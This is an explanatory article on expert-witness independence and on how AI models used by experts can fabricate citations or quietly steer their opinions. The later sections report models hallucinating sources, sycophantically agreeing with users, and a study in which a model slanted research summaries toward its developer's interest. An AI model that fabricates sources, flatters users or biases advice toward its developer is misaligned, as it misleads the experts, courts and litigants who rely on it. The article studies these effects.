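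Two months earlier, a New York court had protected calculations that an expert made while preparing a damages report, because it accepted that they were a draft. An expert may therefore have to hand over notes that work out an idea on a notepad, but can probably keep the same work private if it was typed straight into the report. This distinction makes little sense as a way to protect an expert's reasoning, since both documents show how the expert thought. Courts have not yet settled whether an expert's prompts to an AI model count as notes or as drafts.

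Courts also keep a lawyer's advice to an expert more private than anyone else's. Mainland describes *Fialkowski v. Perry*, in which a plaintiff wrote analyses of the documents in her case and her expert read them while preparing the report. The court made her hand them over. If her lawyer had written them, the passages giving the lawyer's own theories would probably have stayed private.

### A duty to the court

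English judges have relied on the expert's conscience to limit this kind of influence. In *Whitehouse v Jordan*, a boy had suffered brain damage at birth and his family blamed the doctor's use of forceps. Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, complained that a barrister had "settled" the joint report of the family's two professors and that it read like special pleading. Lord Wilberforce, in the House of Lords' decision of December 1980, accepted that experts and lawyers may properly consult each other to some degree, but said that expert evidence should be, and should be seen to be, the expert's independent product, "uninfluenced as to form or content by the exigencies of litigation".

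Mr Justice Cresswell turned this into a list of duties in *The Ikarian Reefer* (1993), a dispute over whether a ship's owners had deliberately run it aground and set it on fire. He thought the trial had lasted longer because some of the experts misunderstood their role. He wrote that experts should never act as advocates, and that they should state the assumptions behind their opinions and deal with facts that count against them. They should also say when a question is outside their field, and tell the other side if they change their minds.

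Part 35 of the English civil procedure rules, in force since 1999, now sets out the expert's overriding duty to the court. It also requires the report to state the substance of all material instructions, written or oral. The other side normally cannot see the instructions or question the expert about them in court unless there are reasonable grounds to think the summary is inaccurate or incomplete. Drafts generally stay confidential. An English court therefore learns more than an American one about what a lawyer formally asked the expert to do, but not much more about what the lawyer said after reading a draft.

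*White Burgess* (2015) is the leading Canadian case on the duty. Shareholders had sued their company's former auditors for negligence after the accounting firm Grant Thornton found problems with the auditors' work. The shareholders chose a partner from another Grant Thornton office as their expert, and the auditors objected that she could hardly contradict her own firm. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an expert must be able and willing to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that the decisive test is whether the opinion would stay the same whichever side had hired the expert. But it let the accountant testify, and told judges to exclude experts on this ground only in very clear cases and otherwise to consider any doubts when weighing the evidence.

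The Ontario Court of Appeal considered lawyers' comments on drafts in *Moore v. Getahun*, also in 2015. A motorcyclist had sued the doctor who treated his broken wrist, and the doctor's lawyer had spent an hour and a half on the phone discussing a draft report with an expert. The trial judge said that lawyers should stop discussing drafts with experts. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because experts often need a lawyer's help to write a clear report that addresses the right legal questions. But it said that a lawyer may not persuade an expert to express a view the expert does not genuinely hold. It also held that drafts and notes of these discussions stay confidential unless the other side can show grounds for a reasonable suspicion of improper influence.

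Leubsdorf and the other academics criticised the American exception for substantial need because a party can hardly prove that it needs documents it has never seen. A party in Ontario has much the same difficulty. So the courts that take the duty most seriously also leave much of the conversation between lawyer and expert private, and trust the expert to resist the lawyer's influence.

### Which kinds of bias can the rules reach?

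How far that trust is justified depends on where the bias comes from. In *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (2008), the law professor David Bernstein distinguished conscious bias, unconscious bias and selection. A consciously biased expert knowingly shades an opinion to suit the client. An unconsciously biased expert tries to be fair but drifts towards the client's view. Selection happens before anyone influences the expert, when a lawyer looks for one who already holds a favourable opinion.

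The duty to the court works best against conscious bias. Because of it, dishonest experts know what they are doing wrong, honest ones have a reason to refuse a lawyer's request, and judges can criticise those who give in. The American exception for pay also helps, because it can reveal a financial motive. Neither does much about unconscious bias, because experts who sign a declaration of impartiality believe it and can't correct a bias they don't notice. Daniel Murrie, a forensic psychologist at the University of Virginia, told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that no expert thinks they are a hired gun, though lawyers may use the term.

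Access to drafts and messages could reveal some unconscious bias, since the other side might see an opinion change after each conversation with the lawyer. The 2010 amendments shielded most of that evidence from disclosure. The other side can still see the facts and assumptions the lawyer supplied. Rule 702 may keep out an expert whose bias has led to a visibly poor method, but not one who makes a series of defensible choices that all favour the client.

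These limits don't address how parties select their experts. Suppose 18 of 20 toxicologists believe that a solvent did not cause a worker's illness. The worker's lawyer finds one of the two who disagree, the company hires one of the 18, and the jury hears one expert on each side. Both experts wrote their own reports, reasoned independently and would have said the same for any client, but the jury may think that toxicologists are evenly divided. Rule 26 makes this kind of selection easier because it normally keeps secret the opinions of experts whom a party consulted but decided not to call. English courts can limit it by ordering the parties to share a single joint expert, and in *Edwards-Tubb v JD Wetherspoon* (2011) the Court of Appeal made a claimant disclose an earlier expert's report before relying on a new one.

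### An experiment on hired experts

In real cases it is hard to separate selection from influence. If the prosecution's psychologist thinks an offender is more dangerous than the defence's psychologist does, the two may always have seen such offenders differently. Murrie and his colleague Marcus Boccaccini had found such differences in Texas cases, but could not tell whether the experts had changed their views to suit the side that hired them.

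To test whether experts are biased by the side that retains them, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to sides themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on evaluating sex offenders in return for paid consulting work. In the end, 108 took part. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. After a short meeting with a lawyer from their supposed side, everyone received the same files on four real offenders.

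The experts scored each offender on two established instruments. The Static-99R mostly requires counting or looking things up, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised calls for more judgment, such as whether someone lacks remorse. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both than those who thought they were working for the defence, a pattern psychologists call the allegiance effect. The gap was much wider on the more subjective Psychopathy Checklist, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

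The largest difference between the two groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. Many experts may still have been unaffected. Because every expert believed they were working for one side or the other, we can't tell from the experiment which group's scores were further from those a neutral expert would have given.

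The effect could be larger in real cases, because real experts may work with a lawyer for months and hope for more work afterwards, whereas these experts had one brief meeting. It could also be smaller, because these experts did not expect to defend their scores in cross-examination. Expecting to do so might have made them more careful.

In *Adversarial Allegiance*, McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl, and told them which side had hired them. The specialists' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interviewer had asked few suggestive questions. When the interview was badly flawed, specialists on both sides concentrated on its flaws. Together with the difference between Murrie's two instruments, this suggests that allegiance has most effect where the evidence leaves the expert room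 for judgment, which is often where courts need experts.

The experts in Murrie's study read the files and chose every score themselves, and no lawyer wrote anything for them, so they would easily have passed the test in *Manning*. But doing the work themselves did not make them impartial, and as a group they failed the acid test in *White Burgess*. Showing their drafts to the other side would probably not have helped either, because the researchers had produced the bias by doing little more than leading them to believe they had a particular client. A safeguard against this kind of bias has to change what experts know when they form their opinions, for instance by hiding the client's identity, or give them less discretion in how they form those opinions.

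## What have courts done with experts who used AI?

Since 2023, American judges have had to apply the rules on expert evidence to experts who used AI. They have rarely needed to decide whether the AI influenced the opinion, because the report usually had a simpler flaw. Some experts cited sources that did not exist, and others could not explain how the AI produced a figure.

### Sources that did not exist

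Later judges often quote *Kohls v. Ellison*, the case in which Professor Hancock cited invented articles. Minnesota bans some deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or sway an election, and the plaintiffs wanted the court to suspend the ban while they challenged it. The state's attorney general defended the ban with declarations from Hancock and another professor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* recounts that Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft his declaration and had not checked the references it supplied.

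Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that this was an honest mistake. Hancock stood by every claim in the declaration, including those that relied on invented articles, and the judge was willing to suppose that the claims were accurate. She still excluded the declaration and refused to consider a corrected one, because he had signed false statements under penalty of perjury, which "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for a court.

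The plaintiffs had also questioned who wrote the declaration. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) pointed out that Hancock admitted pasting ChatGPT's text into his document, and they did not believe his claim to have edited it "extensively". The false references were enough to settle the motion, and Provinzino did not decide how much of the work was his. She said she did not fault him for using AI for research, but warned that the courts suffer when experts "abdicate their independent judgment" in favour of ready-made answers. She also declined to apply Rule 702 in full, since courts are less strict about evidence when a party asks for a temporary order. Her warning has become well known, but she therefore set no test for whether an expert's judgment is independent.

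A magistrate judge in California was more lenient four months later in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright case against the company that makes the AI model Claude. Prindle's *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony* identifies the witness as Olivia Chen, an Anthropic data scientist. Anthropic's side had used Claude to format at least three of her references, and one came out with the wrong title and with authors who had never worked together. Drug & Device Law, a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, quotes the judge calling this "a plain and simple AI hallucination". But the article was real. A person had found it through Google, and the declaration linked to it.

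The judge struck out only the paragraph that contained the false citation, though the mistake also counted against Chen's credibility. In the judge's view, nobody had handed their judgment over to the AI, and Claude had only formatted Chen's references. If Claude had suggested her whole argument and formatted the references correctly, the other side would have had no false citation to complain about.

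The fabrications in a Utah case went much further. Michael Khoury, a whistleblower, sued Mountain West Anesthesia under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when it has been cheated of money. He alleged that anaesthetists had used their phones and other devices during operations billed to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An official from the agency that runs Medicare testified that the use of devices made no difference to what the agency paid, which badly damaged Khoury's case.

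Khoury's side next produced an expert on government standards. According to the defendants' motion, as described in *Competent Testifying Expert Supervision Is Required in the Age of AI* (Padis, 2025), he had drafted parts of his report with ChatGPT. The report contained testimony that the agency had never given and quotations from a "Nevada Medicare Provider Manual" that did not exist. When questioned under oath, he first denied using AI and then admitted it. He had kept neither his prompts nor ChatGPT's answers. Another of Khoury's experts had already cited the report.

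No judge ruled on what the expert had done. Khoury withdrew him, and on 7 August 2025 the court denied as moot the motion to exclude him, according to Mealey's *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes ‘Litany’ of Errors* (2025). The defendants then asked the court to disqualify Khoury and his lawyers. While that request was pending, the Justice Department asked the court to end the suit, which it no longer thought served the government's interests, according to Bass, Berry & Sims, the firm that defended the case. Judge Tena Campbell dismissed the suit on 30 September, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Gets Court to Toss Whistleblower’s Anesthesia Fraud Lawsuit* (2025).

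Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, concluded from these three cases that greater errors bring greater penalties. This fits *Kohls* and *Concord* but not the Utah case, where the fabrications were the worst of the three, yet the court imposed no penalty because the suit ended first.

In *LeDoux v. Outliers*, the plaintiff lost her case after a judge excluded an expert whose report contained false citations. Joann LeDoux, a US Army nurse, claimed that the maker of Thesis supplements had sold her products tainted with amphetamines, and that the Army had court-martialled her after she took them. In July 2026 a federal judge in Tacoma, Washington, sanctioned her lawyer for dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five court filings. Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) puts the sanction at $3,000.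 On 18 August the judge found similar errors in the expert's report and excluded him. Without his evidence LeDoux did not have enough to go to trial, so the judge dismissed her case for good.

The lawyer had also conceded that she helped prepare the expert reports, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*. She said the false citations came from two AI tools she did not understand how to use, and the experts apparently never checked the citations. A judge following *Manning* would have wanted to know how much the expert took part in writing the report. The judge in *LeDoux* instead found the opinion inherently unreliable under Rule 702 because of the citations. If the tools had supplied real references, the lawyer's role in the reports might never have come out.

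### Work the expert could not explain

A New York bankruptcy court came closest to treating AI as a ghostwriter in *In re Celsius Network* (2023). The expert had instructed an AI system to generate a 172-page report, and it finished within 72 hours. He testified that a person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report. He took longer to read the report than the AI took to generate it. Drug & Device Law quotes a passage in which the court began with the fact that the expert had not written the report.

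The court nevertheless excluded the report as unreliable under Rule 702, not because someone else had prepared it. The expert had not looked at the material behind any of the cited sources and did not know what his team had done to check it. No standards had governed how the AI worked. The report also repeated paragraphs and contained other mistakes. The court could therefore reject it without deciding whether an expert may adopt an AI's report after reading the sources and correcting the errors.

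*Matter of Weber* (2024) was a dispute in the wills and trusts court of Saratoga County, New York, over how a trustee had managed a family trust. An expert for the objecting side had calculated the damages and used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check them. On the stand, he could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, say what sources it had used, or explain how it arrived at an answer. The judge then tried the calculation on Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched the expert's.

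This was a sensible experiment, because the calculation should have had only one right answer. But it tested Copilot's consistency rather than the expert's independence. If Copilot had given the same figure every time, the judge would have had less reason to doubt it, even if the expert had accepted it without thinking. The judge also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and the reply was that experts should always verify them. This is much weaker evidence, since a language model will probably produce that caution whether or not its calculations are right.

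The expert would quite possibly have lost even if he had not used Copilot. As Greenberg Traurig explains, the court had already found his valuation speculative, and he had not accounted for fund fees or taxes. The judge's demand that he explain how Copilot works was still severe, because hardly any user could explain how a language model produces a particular sentence. For a calculation, it would have been more useful to ask whether he could show his working and get the same result with a calculator.

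An expert can also fail in this way with software other than chatbots. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a Delaware patent case that Dyer and colleagues describe, a damages expert used two commercial tools that score how important a patent is. He could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculated its scores, and it seemed to have named the wrong owner for the patents in the case. He did understand the other, IPLytics, but that was not enough, because he weighted its factors equally without saying why. One factor was the number of inventors named on the patent, which the judge called a "dubious" sign of its value. The judge excluded his testimony in March 2025.

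### An answer that came after the opinion

The expert in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, a case about a detached axe head, finished his report before he consulted ChatGPT. He had decades of experience in manufacturing but no engineering degree. He thought a good design would have a pin running through the head and the handle. When he later asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle, he was "quite amazed" that the answer matched his opinion. The judge allowed his testimony in April 2025. As quoted by Winston & Strawn, the judge saw "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired the expert's judgment, since he had used it only to confirm an opinion he already held.

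Timing also saved Dr K in *Hoskins*, whose lawyer wrote the report after she had given him her opinions. Timing is good evidence of independence, because an AI's answer can't influence an opinion that is already complete. But the expert in *Weber* had also used AI to check his own work, and this did not help him. The outcomes probably differed because, without the AI, the axe expert still had long experience and a simple mechanical explanation, while the expert in *Weber* had a valuation that the court already distrusted.

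The judge in *Ferlito* took the expert's word for the order of events. A chat with an AI model usually leaves a log showing when the user typed each question, so a court could check such a claim if the expert has kept the log. It would be harder to learn what the expert would have done if the model had disagreed. An expert who consults a model after each report but mentions it only when it agrees will seem to have more support than they do.

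### A conclusion written into the prompt

His ChatGPT logs exposed the engineer whom 3M hired after the explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston. 3M had serviced the factory's gas detectors, and it hired him to say whether it had done so properly. According to Plagiarism Today, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" during the engineer's deposition that looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused the deposition for three hours while someone gathered his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages.

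Press reports about him draw partly on the logs and partly on the people suing his client. Besides the "0% at fault" instruction, the logs show that he asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" in 3M's defence. He also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. Swift (2026) adds in *AI prompts in discovery* that he received a draft seventeen minutes after typing the instruction. The draft opened with a neutral statement that he had been asked to evaluate whether 3M's technician had met the standard of care, but further down the same page it gave 3M "0% technical causative responsibility".

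It is less certain how much of the final report came from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs claim that it was more than 80% and that he designed the report to favour 3M, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness’ exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* gives a range of 85 to 90% but doesn't identify who measured it. It also reports that he admitted in court that ChatGPT had created most of the report, while still defending his credentials as an expert.

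We also can't tell from the logs what he believed before he typed the prompt. His fee would have covered about 190 hours of work, enough time to study the evidence and conclude that 3M had done nothing wrong. If he did so, then he, like Dr K, had his opinion before anyone else put it into words. But Dr K told her lawyer what she thought and why, while the engineer gave ChatGPT a conclusion and left it to find the reasons. His question about the pictures also does not suggest that he had mastered the equipment.

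3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The plaintiffs then called him to the stand so the jury could hear how he had prepared the report. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 people, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. 3M plans to appeal.

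The prompts can hardly have helped 3M, but we can't tell from the verdict how much they hurt it, because other juries have disagreed about the same explosion. One awarded $118 million to seven victims in November 2025 (Jones, 2025, *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims*), and another found in May 2026 that Watson Grinding alone was to blame (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). The verdict also isn't a precedent, because a jury doesn't give reasons that later judges can follow. The trial was in a Texas state court, where the federal Rules 26 and 702 do not apply.

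### Would an accurate report have passed?

False citations were the deciding problem in *Kohls*, *Concord* and *LeDoux*. The experts in *Celsius*, *Weber* and *Jackson* cited nothing false, as far as the rulings show, but they had not read their sources or could not justify their figures. An opposing lawyer can quickly demonstrate any of these faults, but a careful expert can avoid them all and still take the opinion from an AI model.

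Suppose a hospital's expert asks a model to explain why a patient's care was proper. The model gives a fluent answer based on eight real studies. The expert reads all eight, confirms that each supports the argument, rewrites it in plainer words and keeps the prompts. But the answer omits three good studies that support the opposite conclusion, and the expert never looks for them. The opinion avoids the problem in *Kohls* because its sources exist. The expert has read them, unlike the expert in *Celsius*, and can recall the prompt, unlike the expert in *Weber*. The expert could also defend the opinion competently if a judge asked.

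Judges also see only the cases in which something looked wrong. If a model steers an expert and nobody notices, nobody moves to exclude the testimony, so the decisions so far give little idea of how often this happens. False citations will become a less useful warning if models invent fewer of them, because a report with accurate references may rely on a model just as much as Hancock's did.

Swift, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, points out that the instruction that produced a report is visible only if someone obtains the log. He expects people to become more guarded now that they know others may read their prompts. They could ask a model for five ways of framing a question and choose the one they like, and the log would not show what they wanted. The 3M engineer's prompt may therefore be unusual mainly for its candour. The logs are still worth requesting. Minerva26's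 *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a federal judge, in a case brought by the Conservation Law Foundation, has held that the prompts an expert's team used to select documents formed part of the basis for her opinions.

Some lawyers think existing law can already deal with experts who use AI. Courts have long held that one expert may not simply parrot another, and the blog Drug & Device Law argues that the same rule should apply to an expert who parrots an AI program. On this view, *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason, because the main problem with Hancock's declaration was that the expertise might not have been his. The blog argues that courts should exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate how the program works, which it says is impossible for most language models.

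The comparison with parroting is good, and it gives judges a reason to examine more than the citations. But it applies to experts who repeat what they don't understand, and the hospital's expert understands the argument. The proposal to exclude AI-generated reports doesn't help much either, because the hospital's expert rewrote the argument and would probably say, sincerely, that AI had not generated the report.

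Rule 702 should in principle do better, because it applies wherever the opinion came from. Ignoring three good studies is a flaw in the method, and a judge who learns of them can exclude the opinion or give it less weight. The judge in *Jackson* did something similar by asking what the number of inventors has to do with a patent's value. The rule works best when the expert has departed from a recognised way to do the job, such as a systematic search of the medical literature. As with partisan experts, it does little when every choice is defensible.

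Cross-examination has also had some successes. The law firm Hodgson Russ titled its account of *Weber* "Microsoft Copilot Crumbles Under Cross-Examination". Questioning under oath also revealed the use of ChatGPT in the Utah case, but the expert denied it at first, and the other side could show that many quotations in his report were false. In Houston, the lawyers started from the odd-looking citation overlay. The hospital's expert would give lawyers no such clue. They could still ask whether AI had helped, and an honest expert would say yes, then explain that the sources were all genuine and that the conclusion followed from them.

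To get any further, the patient's lawyer would have to know about the three missing studies. Lawyers usually learn such things from their own expert, who would have to find the studies without relying on a model that leaves them out.

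## How can an AI model steer an expert who does not notice?

An expert may not notice an AI model's influence when it helps her with one small task after another, whereas she would know if she had asked it for a complete opinion. Suppose Dr Hall, a breast cancer specialist, is writing a report for a hospital's lawyers. The hospital reported a patient's scan as clear in March, and another hospital found a tumour in November. The court needs to know whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour in March, and how much the delay reduced the patient's chance of surviving for ten years. Dr Hall uses a model all day but never asks it for an opinion to sign, and she would truthfully tell a lawyer who asked that she wrote the report herself.

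### What she reads and what she asks

In the morning Dr Hall has the model pick out the important pages from 900 pages of records and list the main studies on delayed diagnosis. She reads everything on the list carefully. Her authorship is intact, but her own reasoning is weaker than it looks, because she can't weigh a study she has never heard of. The doctor in *Fox v. Makin* had the same problem with his seventeen articles, but he at least knew that a lawyer had chosen them.

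In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) showed how much a model's list of papers can depend on which company has offered the user a job, which should not matter. In their prompts, a user with an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller offer from another asked only for research papers on how much interesting work matters, with short summaries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a 2001 paper arguing that employees can reshape a dull job into a better one. It did so in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also favoured leaving more strongly when Anthropic had made the offer. The paper is real, so checking the references would reveal nothing, and a user who saw one list would not know what the other would have contained.

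Dr Hall could open each source to see whether it supports the model's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians did this. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer to each with the passages it cited. After judging whether the passages supported the model's answer, they could change their own. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more willing to see support in the citations. But reading the sources did not reliably keep physicians from giving up correct answers.

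The model's summary of the records opens with the question of whether the March report followed the national screening guidelines, and Dr Hall builds the first part of her report around it. A radiologist can follow the guidelines and still miss a tumour that most colleagues would have spotted, so Dr Hall may answer the model's question well without answering the court's. Working from the model's question also damages her reasoning, and she is unlikely to notice because nothing in the summary is false. Researchers have mostly tested the effects of suggested answers rather than suggested questions, so it is hard to say how large this effect is.

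### The first number

Dr Hall next asks how much an eight-month delay reduces ten-year survival, and the model gives a figure of 10 percentage points. Without it she would have said 20. After some thought she writes 16. Psychologists call the pull of an initial figure anchoring. One common measure of it, the weight of advice, compares how far she moved with how far away the advice was:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

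For Dr Hall this is (16 − 20) ÷ (10 − 20), or 0.4. Someone who ignored the advice would score 0, and someone who adopted it completely would score 1.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured anchoring in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one. It had more influence under time pressure and less on experts with more professional experience. Experts who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer at a rate of about 7% after seeing a mistaken AI estimate.

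Some of that apparent influence probably isn't real. If the AI was fairly accurate, an expert who looked at the image a second time would tend to move towards its figure even without seeing that figure. Moving towards advice can also be sensible. Rosbach and colleagues note that going halfway is generally rational when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent, and that people on average go only about 30% of the way. So Dr Hall's 16 may well be better than her 20. But if the patient's lawyer asks where the 16 came from, she will point to the studies she read, and she will probably believe they were the source.

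The model may not be an independent adviser either. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which language models also anchored on figures in their prompts. Larger models, and those that reason step by step before answering, seem to do so less, according to a study cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). Suppose the hospital's lawyer mentioned a figure of 8 points in the letter of instruction, and Dr Hall pasted the letter into the model along with the records. The lawyer's 8 may have influenced the model's estimate of 10. In that case, the client's interest has influenced her own estimate through the model and damaged her impartiality, even if she deliberately ignored the lawyer's figure.

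### Sentences she accepts

Dr Hall writes in a word processor that suggests how to finish her sentences. She accepts a few suggestions and rewrites or ignores the rest. The ones she accepts make the text slightly less her own. Experiments on lay people suggest that they may also change what she thinks.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment of this kind, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the version favourable to social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.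 The favourable version moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical version moved them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. The two groups were therefore about 0.4 standard deviations apart, roughly half the largest gap that Murrie and Boccaccini found between experts who believed they were working for opposite sides.

Only 10% of participants who shared the model's opinion, and 30% of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Haste explains part of the effect on what people wrote, because those who finished quickly followed the model most. But even people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences wrote posts that favored its opinion.

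*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the suggestions changed opinions simply because they contained good arguments. In one, some participants read the model's arguments for standardised testing as a list before writing, and others saw them as suggestions while typing. The suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words. The effect may come from writing itself, since people partly infer what they think from what they have written, but the experiments could not establish the mechanism.

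In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks beforehand, then had them write about the death penalty or one of three other topics. They warned some participants in advance that the AI's suggestions would be biased, and told others afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

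Dr Hall should be harder to sway than these participants. She has studied her subject for decades and will have to defend her report under oath, while the participants in 2023 spent about six minutes on a task that paid $1.50. The researchers also made their models much more one-sided than most commercial products are likely to be. She would probably resist a suggestion that contradicted what she knows about tumour growth. But she may be closer to the lay participants when judging whether the radiologist took reasonable care, because no measurement settles that. She also uses a model every working day, rather than just once as they did.

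### Do experts resist better than lay people?

Trials with doctors have mostly measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment close to Dr Hall's own work, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists, who rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were misled more often, and their figures were 80% and 20%.

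AI training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% chose to use ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

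Showing doctors why an AI gave its answer does not reliably protect them from biased advice. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

A very accurate model will mislead few experts in total, but an expert who meets one of its mistakes can't count on her own skill to catch it. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting a wrong AI answer did harm in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. Harm was rare largely because the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. In a tenth of those, adopting its answer did harm.

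Most randomised trials of language models in medicine use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so we may learn little from them about a busy clinic. This matters less for expert witnesses, who also usually work from written records. Time is a bigger difference, because the physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases and an expert may have weeks for one. An expert may also be more careful when expecting cross-examination, which none of these trials included.

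### Agreement and reassurance

Dr Hall tells an AI model that she doubts the tumour was visible in March and asks whether it agrees. It replies that she is right and gives four reasons. Such replies are typical of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or support what the user seems to want. She thinks she has a second opinion, but much of it may be her own opinion reworded, so her reasoning suffers. Her impartiality suffers too, because the theory in her prompt is also her client's.

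*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 American physicians. One group wrote down their diagnoses, then gave them to a customised version of GPT-4 along with the case. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had not seen any diagnoses. The researchers looked for this pattern only after reading the transcripts, and the sample had just 58 cases, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

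Conversations with a sycophantic model can bring people who lean in opposite directions closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults a range of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a model. The model gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people with opposite leanings finished 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the group that had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. A deliberately more sycophantic version of the model narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it.

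Users most likely expected some flattery, discounted it, and still learned from the facts and objections in the model's replies. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that their ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, so a typical model's agreeableness may do less harm than many people fear. Dr Hall, however, has a client who would like a particular answer, and an expert who wants support for that answer may be less inclined to discount the model's agreement.

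Dr Hall pastes in her finished report and asks whether it is sound. The model calls it balanced and well reasoned. She changes nothing, so a comparison of drafts would show no influence, but she may be surer of her opinion and less likely to check it again. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, at least 96% of the physicians agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence was justified, because their scores also rose. But judges and juries give weight to a witness who seems sure, and they can't tell how much of her certainty came from the evidence and how much from the model's reassurance. This again damages her own reasoning, because she has let the model's approval replace a final check.

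### Her slant or the developer's?

When Dr Hall's prompt implies that the hospital did nothing wrong, any resulting slant in the answer comes from her or the lawyers who instructed her. Someone who obtains the log can see it, as 3M's opponents did, and she can avoid much of it by leaving her theory out of the question. A slant from the model's training can appear even when the question is neutral, and it won't be visible in the log. The patient's expert may get the same slant from the same model, which would make both experts less impartial and their errors less independent.

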